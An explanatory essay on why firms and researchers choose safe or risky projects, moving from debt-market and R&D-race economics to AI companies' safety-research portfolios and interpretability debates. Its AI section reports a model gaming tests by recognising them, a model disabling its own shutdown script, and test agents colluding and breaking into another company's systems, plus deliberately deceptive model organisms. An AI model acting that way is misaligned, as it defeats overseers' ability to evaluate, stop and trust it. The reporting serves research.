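*Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) explains why a firm might start out choosing risky projects and later choose safe ones. In the model, lenders can see whether a firm repays, but not which project it chooses or how much it earns. Some firms have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose between the two. A firm that defaults can never borrow again.

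In a numerical example, every project costs 1, which the firm borrows for a year. The safe project returns 1.3. The risky one returns 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it loses 0.1 on average. It can still appeal to the borrower, who keeps what is left after repaying the loan if it succeeds, while the lender bears the loss if it fails. Suppose 60% of firms have only the safe project, nearly all the rest have only the risky one, and a handful can choose. Lenders need to get back 1 on average, so in the first year they charge every firm 1.25. Half the remaining firms with risky projects default each year, so a growing share of the firms that have never defaulted have safe projects, and lenders charge them less.

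The table shows how much a firm that can choose its project gains from each option, including the value of being able to borrow again. The firm values next year's money at 60% of this year's.

| Year | Repayment on a loan of 1 | Gain from the safe project | Gain from the risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Much later | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

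A firm chooses risky projects in its first year, when expensive credit leaves little profit in safe work. If it survives, it switches to safe projects, because a clean record has become too valuable to lose. Holmström took this as a reason to expect established firms to be conservative.

But in Diamond's model the risky project is a bad one, so reputation helps by reducing excessive risk-taking. For reputation to cause under-investment, the risky project has to be the better one. Suppose it returns 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5, and that a patient firm with a clean record pays 1.00 and values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Choosing safe projects forever is worth 3.0 to this firm. Taking the risky project once and then returning to safe ones is worth 2.35, because half the time the firm loses its credit, so it turns down the project with the higher average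 return.

Even this version applies only where a failed project makes the firm miss a repayment. A company that funds a small long shot from its sales revenue will still repay its lenders if the project fails. The lenders' opinion should matter most to a medium-sized firm that borrows heavily for one big project. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) finds that offering security can help an honest borrower build a record, but such a firm may have few assets to offer. *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets* (Asano, 2016) shows that the discipline that reputation imposes can also collapse when interest rates fall over time and firms can pledge more of their returns to lenders.

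### Why share buyers can make a firm short-sighted without being fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that a manager who cares about the share price can still have a reason to inflate profits even if investors see through it. Many economists had assumed the opposite, and so dismissed complaints about short-term pressure from the stock market.

In his model, investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that investors cannot see, such as the extra staff time that would win a customer's long-term loyalty, but next year's earnings then fall by more than the amount gained. Investors know that managers do this and subtract the expected amount from every firm's earnings. A manager who refused would face the same deduction and look worse than she is. So she makes the cuts too, which makes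 the deduction accurate, and the firm loses good investments even though investors are not deceived.

Suppose investors require a return r, the manager sells a fraction s of her shares at today's price each year, and a is the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they forecast the future. Stein's result implies that she will reject any unseen one-year investment that returns less than

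(1 + r)(1 + sa/r)/(1 − s) − 1.

If she never sells (s = 0), the required return is r. With r at 8% and s at only 2%, it is about 10% when investors ignore current earnings, 16% when a is 0.2, and 32% when a is 0.8. The 16% is close to the 15% that US finance chiefs said they demanded, but the inputs are invented, so the match is not evidence of what those firms were doing. Making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares lowers s, and Holmström thought the short waiting periods of the 1990s had made short-termism worse.

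Narayanan found a similar effect involving managers' pay in *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results* (1985). A manager with private information about her decisions may choose early profits over larger later ones, because early profits improve her reputation sooner and so raise her wages. She is less tempted if she is experienced, has a long contract or works in a risky business.

Both models concern when a project pays off, and neither gives the manager a reason to dislike variance itself. Stein expected less short-termism at a start-up whose future depends on a product that does not exist yet, because investors can learn little about that future from its current earnings. A mature firm has steady earnings that investors watch closely. He therefore argued that a biotechnology company might do better on its own than inside a mature business, which could drain its funds to keep up this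 year's profits.

Holmström gave two reasons why large firms should suffer more. More of them have publicly traded shares, and their managers can quietly move money among more activities. Research spending is partly protected because companies report it separately. But the published total does not show how much goes to work that will pay off next year, so a manager can shift money from long-term projects to short-term ones without changing the total.

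Stein's example of how firms respond is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker. In 1980 it set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology companies, and by the end of 1984 it had put over $28 million into more than a dozen ventures. The ventures' running losses did not appear in Analog's earnings until 1985, when a change in accounting standards forced the company to include them. Over the next three years, those losses averaged 18% of its profits. Its new investments in ventures fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research continued to grow as a share of sales. The accounting change could have caused this fall even if the ventures' prospects had stayed the same, but this is only one company, and it may have had other reasons to cut back.

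*Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1994) finds under-investment when investors cannot see how much a firm invests, and over-investment when they can see the amount but not how productive it is. In the second case, a manager spends heavily to suggest that she has good projects. A much-publicised research programme could be too large for this reason.

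In Stein's model, investors price shares correctly given what they know. *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that decisions are short-sighted even if everyone is rational and forward-looking. In its model, individual firms invest too much and then close projects that are still worth finishing, while the economy as a whole invests too little. Closing a long-shot project early could be as damaging as refusing to start it.

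### Evidence on reputation and the wish for a quiet life

A manager who avoids difficult projects may be protecting her reputation, or she may want an easy time. The remedy depends on the reason, because protection from dismissal should encourage a worried manager to take more risks but should lead a lazy one to work even less.

Executives admit to short-termism. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that reduced value slightly. About three-quarters agreed that concern for their outside reputation was a reason to hit such targets. This suggests that the motive is reputation rather than laziness, although respondents may be unwilling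 to report laziness. The survey questions were also about timing, not the chance of failure.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compares US firms that went public with firms that filed to do so and then withdrew. Firms might withdraw because their research was going badly, so Bernstein used swings in the NASDAQ index in the two months after filing, which affect the decision but have little to do with any one firm's research. Going public reduced the average number of citations to a firm's patents by about 40% and did not change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed produced less influential work, and the firms bought more technology from outside.

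Inventors may have left simply because the flotation made some of them rich. But Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders. A manager who only wanted a quiet life would have used that security to do less. The purchases from outside also mean that the firms may not have become less innovative overall.

*Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, by Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales (2013), is the most direct attempt to separate the two explanations. It covers about 800 large US firms in the 1990s. Firms with more of their shares held by institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, produced more patents, weighted by citations, for a given research budget. Ten percentage points more institutional ownership went with about 7% more citation-weighted patents. Institutions might just buy into innovative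 firms, so Aghion and his colleagues also used additions to the S&P 500, which lead funds to buy a firm's shares for reasons other than its innovation, and they still found the link.

Institutional owners could increase innovation by forcing lazy managers to work, or by learning enough about the firm to avoid blaming good managers for bad luck. Aghion and colleagues found that institutional ownership mattered more for innovation in competitive industries. If laziness were the problem, it should matter less there, because competition already forces managers to work. The researchers also found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the firm. Both results fit career concerns and the long-shot calculation, in which a failure does little harm to a manager's reputation if the people judging it know what the manager attempted.

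Todd Gormley and David Matsa's *Playing It Safe?* (2016) is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the rest. It examined laws that 33 US states passed between 1985 and 1991 to make hostile takeovers more difficult. Because states adopted the laws at different times, Gormley and Matsa could compare firms that had just gained protection with firms that had not. Managers took fewer risks once protected, although they should have taken more if fear of losing their jobs in a takeover had been holding them back. Their firms' shares became less volatile, and they bought companies in other lines of business, which reduced the risk of financial distress but lowered the value of their own firms.

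This looks like a dislike of risk rather than laziness, because buying and absorbing another company is hard work. Managers' wealth and careers depend on a single firm, and a manager who no longer fears a takeover can still lose her job if the firm collapses. The laws protected managers without helping anyone judge their decisions, whereas the institutions that Aghion and colleagues studied seem to have done both. Gormley and Matsa also found that larger shareholdings, a standard remedy for managers who neglect the owners' interests, made the problem worse, because they tie more of a manager's wealth to the firm.

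## Whether competition makes research too safe or too risky

The explanations so far come from inside the firm, but competition could also affect how cautious a firm is. When several firms pursue the same discovery, the first to make it usually takes most of the profit. Economists have debated since 1980 whether this makes firms more or less cautious, mostly by comparing firms' choices with what would be best for society.

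### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, are pursuing the same discovery. A safe method takes five years. A risky one takes either two years or eight, with equal odds, so it also takes five years on average. The first firm to finish wins a prize equal to the discovery's full value to society, and the firms split it if they finish together. Nobody in the example dislikes risk or hides their effort, which isolates the effect of rivalry.

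If both firms use the safe method, the discovery comes in year 5. If only Ash takes the risk, the discovery comes in year 2 half the time and in year 5 otherwise, because Birch finishes first whenever Ash is slow. The average is 3.5 years. If both take the risk and their luck is independent, the discovery comes in year 2 three times out of four and in year 8 otherwise, which also averages 3.5 years.

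Each firm has an even chance of winning whichever methods the two use, so its choice of method matters to it only because an earlier win is worth more. With a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a win in year 2 is worth 82.6 today, a win in year 5 is worth 62.1, and a win in year 8 is worth 46.7.

| Methods | Ash's expected prize | Birch's expected prize | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
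| Both safe | 31.0 | 31.0 | 62.1 |
| Ash risky, Birch safe | 41.3 | 31.0 | 72.4 |
| Both risky | 36.8 | 36.8 | 73.6 |

Each firm does better with the risky method whatever the other does. If the two methods cost the same, society also does best when both firms use the risky one. But when Birch joins Ash in using it, Birch gains 5.8 and Ash loses 4.5, so society gains only 1.3. If the risky method costs an extra 3, Birch will still switch, although society would be better off with one firm on each method.

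The gap between the firm's gain and society's gain widens with more rivals. If four firms are already using the risky method, a fifth firm using the safe method wins only when all four are slow, which happens one time in sixteen. Switching to the risky method raises the fifth firm's expected prize from 3.9 to 16.3, while society gains less than 0.2.

### Why theorists reached opposite answers

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, analysed research strategies whose risks were either independent or perfectly correlated. They found that competition in research can push the pace of innovation beyond the socially best level, and that the market may take too little risk at the same time.

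De Meza and Klette (1986) contradicted them in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* by showing that, in a winner-takes-all patent race with symmetric invention times, the market cannot be safer than society would want and may be riskier. The race between Ash and Birch is symmetric because years 2 and 8 are equally likely and equally far from year 5. When Ash alone takes the risk, Birch's prospects don't change, so Ash's gain equals society's gain. The private and social gains differ only when both firms take the risk.

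If the distribution of completion times is not symmetric, competition can make research too safe instead. Suppose the risky method takes one year with probability 0.25 and about 6.3 years otherwise, so the average is still five. If Ash tried it against Birch's safe method, Ash would win only a quarter of the time, and its expected prize would fall from 31.0 to 22.7. Society would gain 7.2 from the attempt, because a discovery in year 1 is worth so much, but Birch would gain 15.5 from Ash's frequent failures. Both firms therefore stay with the safe method, and the market takes too little risk. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, made the general point that the gap between the private and the social choice of risk depends on skewness.

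Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, found that firms often take too much risk in races where the best product wins. In their example, two firms, Ash and Birch, compete for a prize equal to the quality of the winning product. The quality of Birch's product is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Ash can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. Birch wins half the time either way, but against the wider range it wins less often when its product is excellent and more often when its product is poor, so its average prize is smaller. The wider range raises Ash's expected prize by 0.28 and lowers Birch's by 0.06, so society gains 0.22. Ash would therefore pay up to 0.28 for the riskier project, slightly more than the project's value to society.

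Dasgupta and Maskin's proof assumes that very good results are fairly common. Specifically, doubling the quality of a result must cut its probability density by less than half. Long shots seldom meet this condition, because nearly all their probability is on results of zero or near-zero quality. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a project that fails it might still attract too much investment. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

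Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, returned to the older view that competition leads firms to take less risk than is best for society. This happens because a firm's gain from a project can include a prize that its rival would otherwise have won. The effect is strongest for safe projects, since the rival would probably have completed those anyway.

Suppose Birch has one team on a safe project, which succeeds 90% of the time and is worth 2, and another on a long shot, which succeeds 10% of the time and is worth 10. Ash has one team to assign. Each team succeeds or fails independently, and if two teams succeed at the same project, they split its prize.

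| If Ash's team joins | Ash's expected prize | Part taken from Birch | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe project | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| The long shot | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Ash chooses the safe project, although society would gain five times as much from the long shot. If Birch were not also working on the safe project, Ash's choice would be right for society too, because the safe project would then add 1.8. So the bias arises because firms crowd into the safe project, and it could be small in a field where firms rarely work on the same thing.

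In *R&D Portfolio and Market Structure*, Kwon (2010) modelled firms competing for several patents at once and also found a bias away from risky research, even with rational firms and no imitation. A market with strong patents could therefore spend heavily on research and still produce few major innovations. Tougher competition does move firms in the model towards risky research, as in the race with five firms. But it also moves them away from basic research, so more risk-taking need not mean more work on fundamental questions.

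### Taking the same risk twice

Rivalry can also lead firms to bet on the same idea, much as herding does. Suppose Birch can join Ash on its risky method, so that both finish in year 2 or both in year 8. Birch joins because its expected prize would be 32.3, compared with 31.0 from the safe method. Ash's expected prize falls from 41.3 to 32.3, and the value to society falls from 72.4 to 64.6.

Birch would prefer an independent risky method, which would give it 36.8. This fits Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's finding that neither firms nor society prefer correlated projects as such. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, which assumes that unusual approaches cost more, firms do choose projects that are too alike. If the independent method costs an extra 6, Birch will stay with Ash's idea, although a separate attempt would be worth 9 more to society. A firm that chooses a different method makes its rival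 more likely to succeed in cases where the firm itself fails, but it earns nothing for giving society that insurance.

Dasgupta and Maskin proved a similar result for projects that either succeed or fail. It holds even if firms dislike risk and the winner collects only part of the social benefit, provided a lone winner earns at least as much as two winners would together. They connected the result to what the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently. Some duplication is worthwhile because any one attempt may fail, so the existence of multiples doesn't show waste, but Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively concluded that there are too many multiples. Historians rarely record the scientists who tried the same problem and failed, so multiples understate how much work overlaps.

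The result depends on what happens when two firms succeed together. *The road not taken* finds that more intense competition, defined as any outside change that lowers firms' profits, increases the variety of approaches and reduces duplication. Suppose that firms that finish the race together fight a price war that leaves both with nothing. Birch would then get nothing from copying Ash's idea, 20.7 from an independent risky method and 31.0 from the safe method, so it would choose the safe method. Society would get 72.4, close to the best available.

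Duplication may be most common where the technology is risky. *Market and Technical Risk in R&D*, by Gerlach, Roende and Stahl, models firms that choose both which project to pursue and how risky a technology to use. In one kind of equilibrium, firms pursue similar projects with risky technologies or different projects with safe ones. A firm whose rival has a 10% chance of success can target the most valuable part of the market, because the rival probably won't end up competing there, but if the rival has a 90% chance, the firm does better to target another part. A field can therefore contain many projects that will probably fail while most targets are not pursued at all.

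### Questions too close to what is known

Researchers may choose cautious questions even when they have no rivals. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024) studies academic science, where discoveries are valued for improving decisions rather than for generating sales. It treats questions as points on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. A known answer therefore helps people guess the answers around it, but the guesses become less certain with distance. People act on a guess only if its variance is below a limit, q.

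Beyond the edge of current knowledge, the variance of an answer equals its distance from the nearest known one. Answering a question at a distance d, up to 4q, adds

d − d²/(6q)

to the value of knowledge. This is highest at d = 3q, where the gain is 1.5q. A closer question helps with too few others, and a more distant one leaves too much uncertainty in between. But distant answers are also harder to find, and the researcher bears the cost of the search. She therefore picks a distance between 2q and 3q, and sometimes fails even then.

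A "moonshot" in this model is a question more than 3q beyond the edge of what is known. Answering one at 6q is worth only about 1.15q immediately, but it makes the next researcher's work easier. If she works halfway between that answer and the old edge, her discovery is worth about 1.85q, and the variance she faces is 1.5q, half of what it would be at the same distance beyond the edge. No researcher who is rewarded only for the immediate value of her own discovery will choose the moonshot, even if research costs her nothing.

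A patient funder may want to pay for a moonshot, but only if research is moderately costly. When research is free, ordinary steps of 3q always succeed, so a moonshot adds nothing. When research is very expensive, later researchers will probably fail with or without a moonshot. Carnehl and Schneider also assume that researchers ignore earlier failures, so one failure stops all further progress unless the funder steps in. This assumption probably exaggerates how easily a field gets stuck, and some of a moonshot's value in the model comes from preventing that.

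### Novelty in drug development

Drug development is a good place to look for a lack of novelty, because a molecule's structure shows how new it is before anyone knows whether it works. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) compares each drug candidate with all earlier ones using the Tanimoto score, which measures how much of their chemical structure two molecules share. A candidate is novel if even the most similar earlier one is quite different. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their structure with an earlier one.

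Among drug candidates that entered development in the same quarter for the same disease, those that were one standard deviation more novel were 24% less likely to be approved by the US regulator. Their patents were also worth about 10% more, judging by the effect on the company's share price. Drug companies patent early, so this value should already allow for the chance of failure and the cost of development. On average, then, more novel drugs looked like the better investment for the companies' owners, which raises the question of why firms did not develop more of them.

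One possibility is that good novel candidates are scarce. Krieger and colleagues tested this using Medicare Part D, which extended US prescription cover for the elderly. The extra cover was worth most to firms whose longest-lasting patents happened to be on drugs that older people use. These firms developed more novel drugs, including drugs for children, but did not develop more close copies. The additional drugs were also more valuable on average. Among listed firms, those that had held little cash responded this way, but those with large reserves did not.

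So firms had been passing up promising candidates. Krieger and colleagues attribute this to the cost of raising money from outside investors, which makes a firm avoid projects that might leave it short of cash. The firms were therefore investing less than would have been best for their owners' return, for a reason unrelated to rivalry. The results also differ from the earlier finding that bigger firms do less radical work, since novel drugs made up 56% of large firms' candidates and 47% of smaller firms'.

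*Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a drug candidate's novelty made it about 15% less likely to go from laboratory and animal tests into human trials. The novel drugs that won approval earned more than other approved drugs, which suggests that firms had held them to a higher standard. Firms were even more selective in disease areas with many active competitors.

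Their explanation is that rivals learn from a firm's failures. The Japanese company Sankyo stopped developing compactin, a cholesterol drug, because of adverse effects in animals. Merck went on to develop a chemical relative, lovastatin, which became the first approved statin in 1987. Frankel and colleagues traced such successors across the industry and found that most of the successors' revenue came from those that followed failed drugs. A firm with many competitors can expect to keep less of that revenue, so it has less reason to try something new. However, the comparison can't rule out other differences between crowded and less crowded disease areas, such as how well scientists understand the disease.

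### Which conditions favour which bias

Competition is most likely to make research too risky when early and late results are about equally likely, many firms are racing for one prize, and the risky method costs more than the safe one. It is most likely to make research too safe when success is rare but very valuable, rivals already crowd the safe projects, and competitors learn as much from a failed attempt as the firm that paid for it.

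Models that predict too little variance describe long-shot research better than models of symmetric races do. The drug evidence supports the same conclusion, but drug companies have to disclose much of their research. A company that can keep its failures secret has less reason to fear that rivals will learn from them, though other firms may then repeat the same failed experiments.

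## Risky safety research and what AI companies are known to fund

AI safety research has no measure of novelty like the chemical comparison economists use for drugs. The evidence on what AI companies fund comes from their published papers, what their researchers write about their own choices, and a few accidents that became public.

A chatbot runs on a model, a huge set of numbers that computers adjust until the model produces useful text. Engineers don't write its rules, so they can read every number and still not know how it will behave in a new situation. AI safety research looks for ways to prevent such systems from causing serious harm. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) studied the part they call safe AI development: building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks through misuse or accident. They excluded work such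 as protecting models from theft or defending society against attacks that use AI.

Much of this work is routine, such as checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Ambitious safety research aims for a large advance in understanding or directing AI systems, but has a high chance of producing nothing usable.

### Nothing found, something embarrassing found, or harm done

People call safety research "risky" for different reasons, most obviously because it may yield nothing. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically, so that engineers could design AI systems on firmer principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, was one of the field's main supporters for years, but has since moved away from it because it came to doubt that the work would produce significant results in time.

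A study may also embarrass the company with its findings, even if it is almost sure to produce an answer. For example, when Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recounts that the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signal that went with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

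Finally, the research itself may do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that can act on a computer without step-by-step instructions) could carry out cyberattacks. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Funding many projects reduces the risk of finding nothing, but not the risk of harm or embarrassment. Embarrassing findings about the same product tend to add up instead of cancelling out. So a company could be willing to fund long shots but avoid research that might make it look bad, or accept that research but avoid long shots.

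### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read the titles and abstracts and put each of the 80 relevant papers in the best-fitting category. They also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful, and used the answers to predict what companies would do next.

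| Research area | What it involves | Papers | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 (39%) | Stays strong |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Working out what a model's numbers compute | 19 (24%) | Stays strong |
| Robustness | Keeping models reliable in unusual situations or under attack | 10 (13%) | Stays strong |
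| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 (11%) | Stays strong |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain resources or control | 3 (4%) | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they represent as true | 3 (4%) | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | Building new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 (3%) | Stays neglected |
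| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately training models to misbehave, to study them | 1 (1%) | Stays neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | Preventing harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays neglected |
| Control | Limiting the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned | 0 | Grows somewhat |

The most common kind of research was also the most commercially useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but makes chatbots much more helpful. Safety by design offered companies little in the near term, and a model that is easier to prove safe may at first be less capable.

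However, the categories are a poor guide to variance. "Human feedback" covers well-tested training methods, but also debate, an unproven idea in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the proven methods, but did not count the papers on each kind. Interpretability also includes both proven and unproven work. A company could therefore publish nothing on safety by design and still do very risky research in other categories. There is also no benchmark for how much of the research should be on safety by design, since that depends on how likely it is to work and how valuable it would be.

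The counts exclude research that the companies did not publish. Delaney and colleagues thought this omission probably matters most for robustness research, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. Companies may keep safety work secret for commercial reasons if it also improves a product, and some researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

They miss some published work too. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post that shared the study, Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the study left out about half of his team's interpretability output. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers didn't have the right words in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other companies. He had counted some short research updates from Anthropic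 because Anthropic called them papers on its website, while Conmy's team had published similar work as blog posts.

Conmy listed seven missing items, some of which count only under a broad definition of interpretability. Adding all of them would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of the total and barely change the rest. Omissions affect the small categories more, since a second paper on model organisms would have doubled that category. Counting papers also leaves out the size of projects, and one large project can matter more than ten small papers. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected in the same discussion to counting papers at all. He thought research outside the companies was competitive with research inside them and had probably contributed more to safety overall.

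### How the forecast has held up

The forecast was least accurate for model organisms, at least at Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid this work because it could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and because a court may treat a company as negligent if it knew how its product could fail. They said Anthropic might be an exception because its researchers had pioneered the method. The only model-organism paper they counted had shown that models trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training.

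Anthropic did continue this work. In one exercise, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described several more models that the company had trained to misbehave, including one that wrote subtly sabotaged code. Researchers used them to test whether a new monitoring method could detect bad intentions, a practical use to which the 2024 analysis gave little weight.

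Google DeepMind's interpretability team has been less keen on model organisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* excludes specially built ones from the settings it recommends for open-ended research, and sets a higher standard for projects that use them. It gives a scientific reason, which is that a model trained to misbehave may have quirks that a naturally trained one would not. The forecast may therefore be right about what some companies do but mistaken about their reasons.

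A reader of the 2024 study had also questioned its reasoning, arguing that if researchers tried to build badly behaved models and found it difficult, that would be evidence that AI is easier to make safe, which would weaken the case for regulation. A company's reason to fear this research therefore depends on what it expects to find.

The prediction that honesty and unlearning would attract more work looks more accurate. In the July 2026 research, Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in the company's tests, even though it had not been trained on its behaviour in those tasks. By then Anthropic had also published work on an "off switch" for knowledge that can be used for both good and harm, and the aim of that work is much the same as that of unlearning.

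Multi-agent safety is harder to judge. Google DeepMind already had a team on game theory and multi-agent systems in 2024, but the search missed most of its work. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies had weak incentives in this area because nobody knows whom to blame when several AI systems cause harm together. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. In this case the blame was clear, because all the agents belonged to one company. That should give companies that run large groups of agents a stronger reason to study how those agents interact than Delaney and colleagues supposed in 2024.

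Safety by design still looks like the best example of an area that companies neglect. The closest recent work comes from OpenAI, where researchers have trained small models from scratch to be easier to understand. These models are a variation on the standard way of building AI, and Delaney and colleagues reserved the category for alternatives to it. The British government, however, committed £59 million to one such alternative in 2024.

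### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability research shows more closely how a company chooses between a long shot and a safer project, because researchers who favor each have explained their reasons. Its most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a model completely, explaining its billions of numbers in terms a person can follow. That might reveal whether a model is deceiving its developers even when its answers look harmless.

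Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on one possible route, a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It represents the activity inside a model as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers hoped each feature would match an idea a person could recognise, such as "French" or "deception". They measured progress by how accurately the combined features reproduced the original activity.

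The accuracy improved, and a perfect copy would be excellent, but the team did not know how much error was acceptable or what a slightly better copy would let them do. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that detectors built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The features also worked badly for removing unwanted knowledge, but they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, including internal signs of whether a model knew facts about a person. The team concluded that the method did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into it.

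In 2025 the team changed its approach. Researchers now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first. They aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and drop it if they see no sign of progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for this approach using the Sonnet 4.5 tests, in which a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

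In one case the simple method was to read what the model wrote, and the researchers did not need to look at its internal activity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

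Checking a project after two weeks lets a team stop it early, which makes high-variance research more valuable when early results are informative. Suppose a full project takes 26 weeks and one in ten would succeed. If half of the projects that would succeed show a good sign within two weeks, and a tenth of the others do, a team that continues only the projects with a good sign gets one success for every 107 weeks of work on average. Without the check, it would need 260 weeks. But if the projects that would succeed are slow to develop, and only a tenth of them show a good sign within two weeks, just like the others, the team would need 440 weeks per success with the check, because it would stop nine in ten of the projects that would have succeeded.

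The team accepts part of this objection, agreeing that the most important insights may come from undirected work that a short deadline would end. It thinks some of the field should work this way, though its members disagree about how much. It argues for moving towards practical work on the grounds that researchers enjoy open-ended science and so already do too much of it. It also allows longer deadlines where results take longer to appear, and lets researchers continue after two weeks with good reason.

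In the comments, one critic argued that people who plan backwards from a desired impact will miss the most important discoveries, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps and that such steps could substantially reduce the risks from AI. A third had doubted the ambitious approach for years and thought its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

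A member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, defended the aim of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and complete understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Complete understanding would also be more likely to remain useful when AI systems change, because researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail.

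The post reports measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, it does so by training special models that are easier to explain, whereas the older work explained an existing model. According to the post, the newer method cannot itself scale up to the largest models. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers have devised.

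Few researchers want to write a paper that meets those strict tests, because it may look no more impressive than an older one. The post argues that the field should give more credit for rigour. It also concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but defends the attempt as a big gamble with large potential benefits.

One commenter replied that a large payoff is not enough if the goal is out of reach. The commenter argued that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter still wanted most of these projects in the field's portfolio, because they might produce new tools and remain useful for very different AI systems. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much ambitious work there should be.

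The episode shows a company team moving away from high-variance research, but it isn't clear evidence of under-investment. The team spent a good part of a year on the ambitious approach and stopped after disappointing results, which is what a funder should want if the results were informative. Nothing in the post suggests that managers forced the change. Stopping would be under-investment if the ambitious approach was still worth more than the work that replaced it, and neither side has a reliable estimate of that.

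### A large discovery at Anthropic

Anthropic was still publishing ambitious interpretability work in 2026. In July, Gurnee and colleagues released *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests an idea from neuroscience called global workspace theory. According to the theory, most of the brain's specialised systems work separately and without awareness, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a small shared channel that all these systems can use.

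The researchers looked for something similar in Claude. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They could then list the words whose patterns were active at any moment, including words the model never wrote. When the model was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" was active before it answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

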